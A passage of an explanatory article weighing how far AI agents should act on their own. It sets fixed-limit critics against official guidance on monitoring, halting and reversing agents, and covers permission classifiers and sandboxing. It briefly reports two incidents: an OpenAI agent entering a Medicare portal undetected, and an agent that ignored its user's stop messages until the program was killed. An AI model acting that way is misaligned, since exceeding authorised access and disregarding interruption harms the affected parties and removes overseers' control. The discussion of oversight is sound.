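Some critics want limits that stay in place however well an agent has behaved. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that giving an agent more control increases the risks to people. They oppose building agents that can write and run their own code without preset constraints, and prefer systems that keep a person in charge of some decisions.

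Official advice is less absolute. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate, which leads the country's cyber security, recommended explicit limits on what agents may plan and do on their own (ASD, 2026). It also said organisations should be able to watch an agent as it works, halt it and, where necessary, reverse its actions. The guidance appeared five weeks after the Medicare break-in. At that time, the government had not identified the break-in, and OpenAI had not found it in its own records.

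Others think that constantly asking the user for permission is a poor safeguard that mostly shifts blame to the user. Anthropic built its classifier partly for this reason. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that agents are more useful when they can run without stopping, but he distrusts using an AI model as the safeguard because it can miss things unpredictably. He prefers fixed rules that limit which files and network connections the agent can use.

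The two camps disagree less about an office server than they appear to, because having the agent work in a restricted copy with a good backup meets most of the demands of both. They differ over work that cannot be done in a copy, such as negotiating by email or buying goods. Critics who want narrow limits accept that the agent will often wait for a person's approval, but a user with hundreds of messages to answer may find such an agent hardly worth having.

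Anthropic's experienced users tend to watch the agent and interrupt it when needed, which requires someone to be present and a working stop button. Yue was present, but her messages went to the agent as more conversation, and only killing the program stopped it. No one intervened when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, and the company documented the break-in almost two months later.
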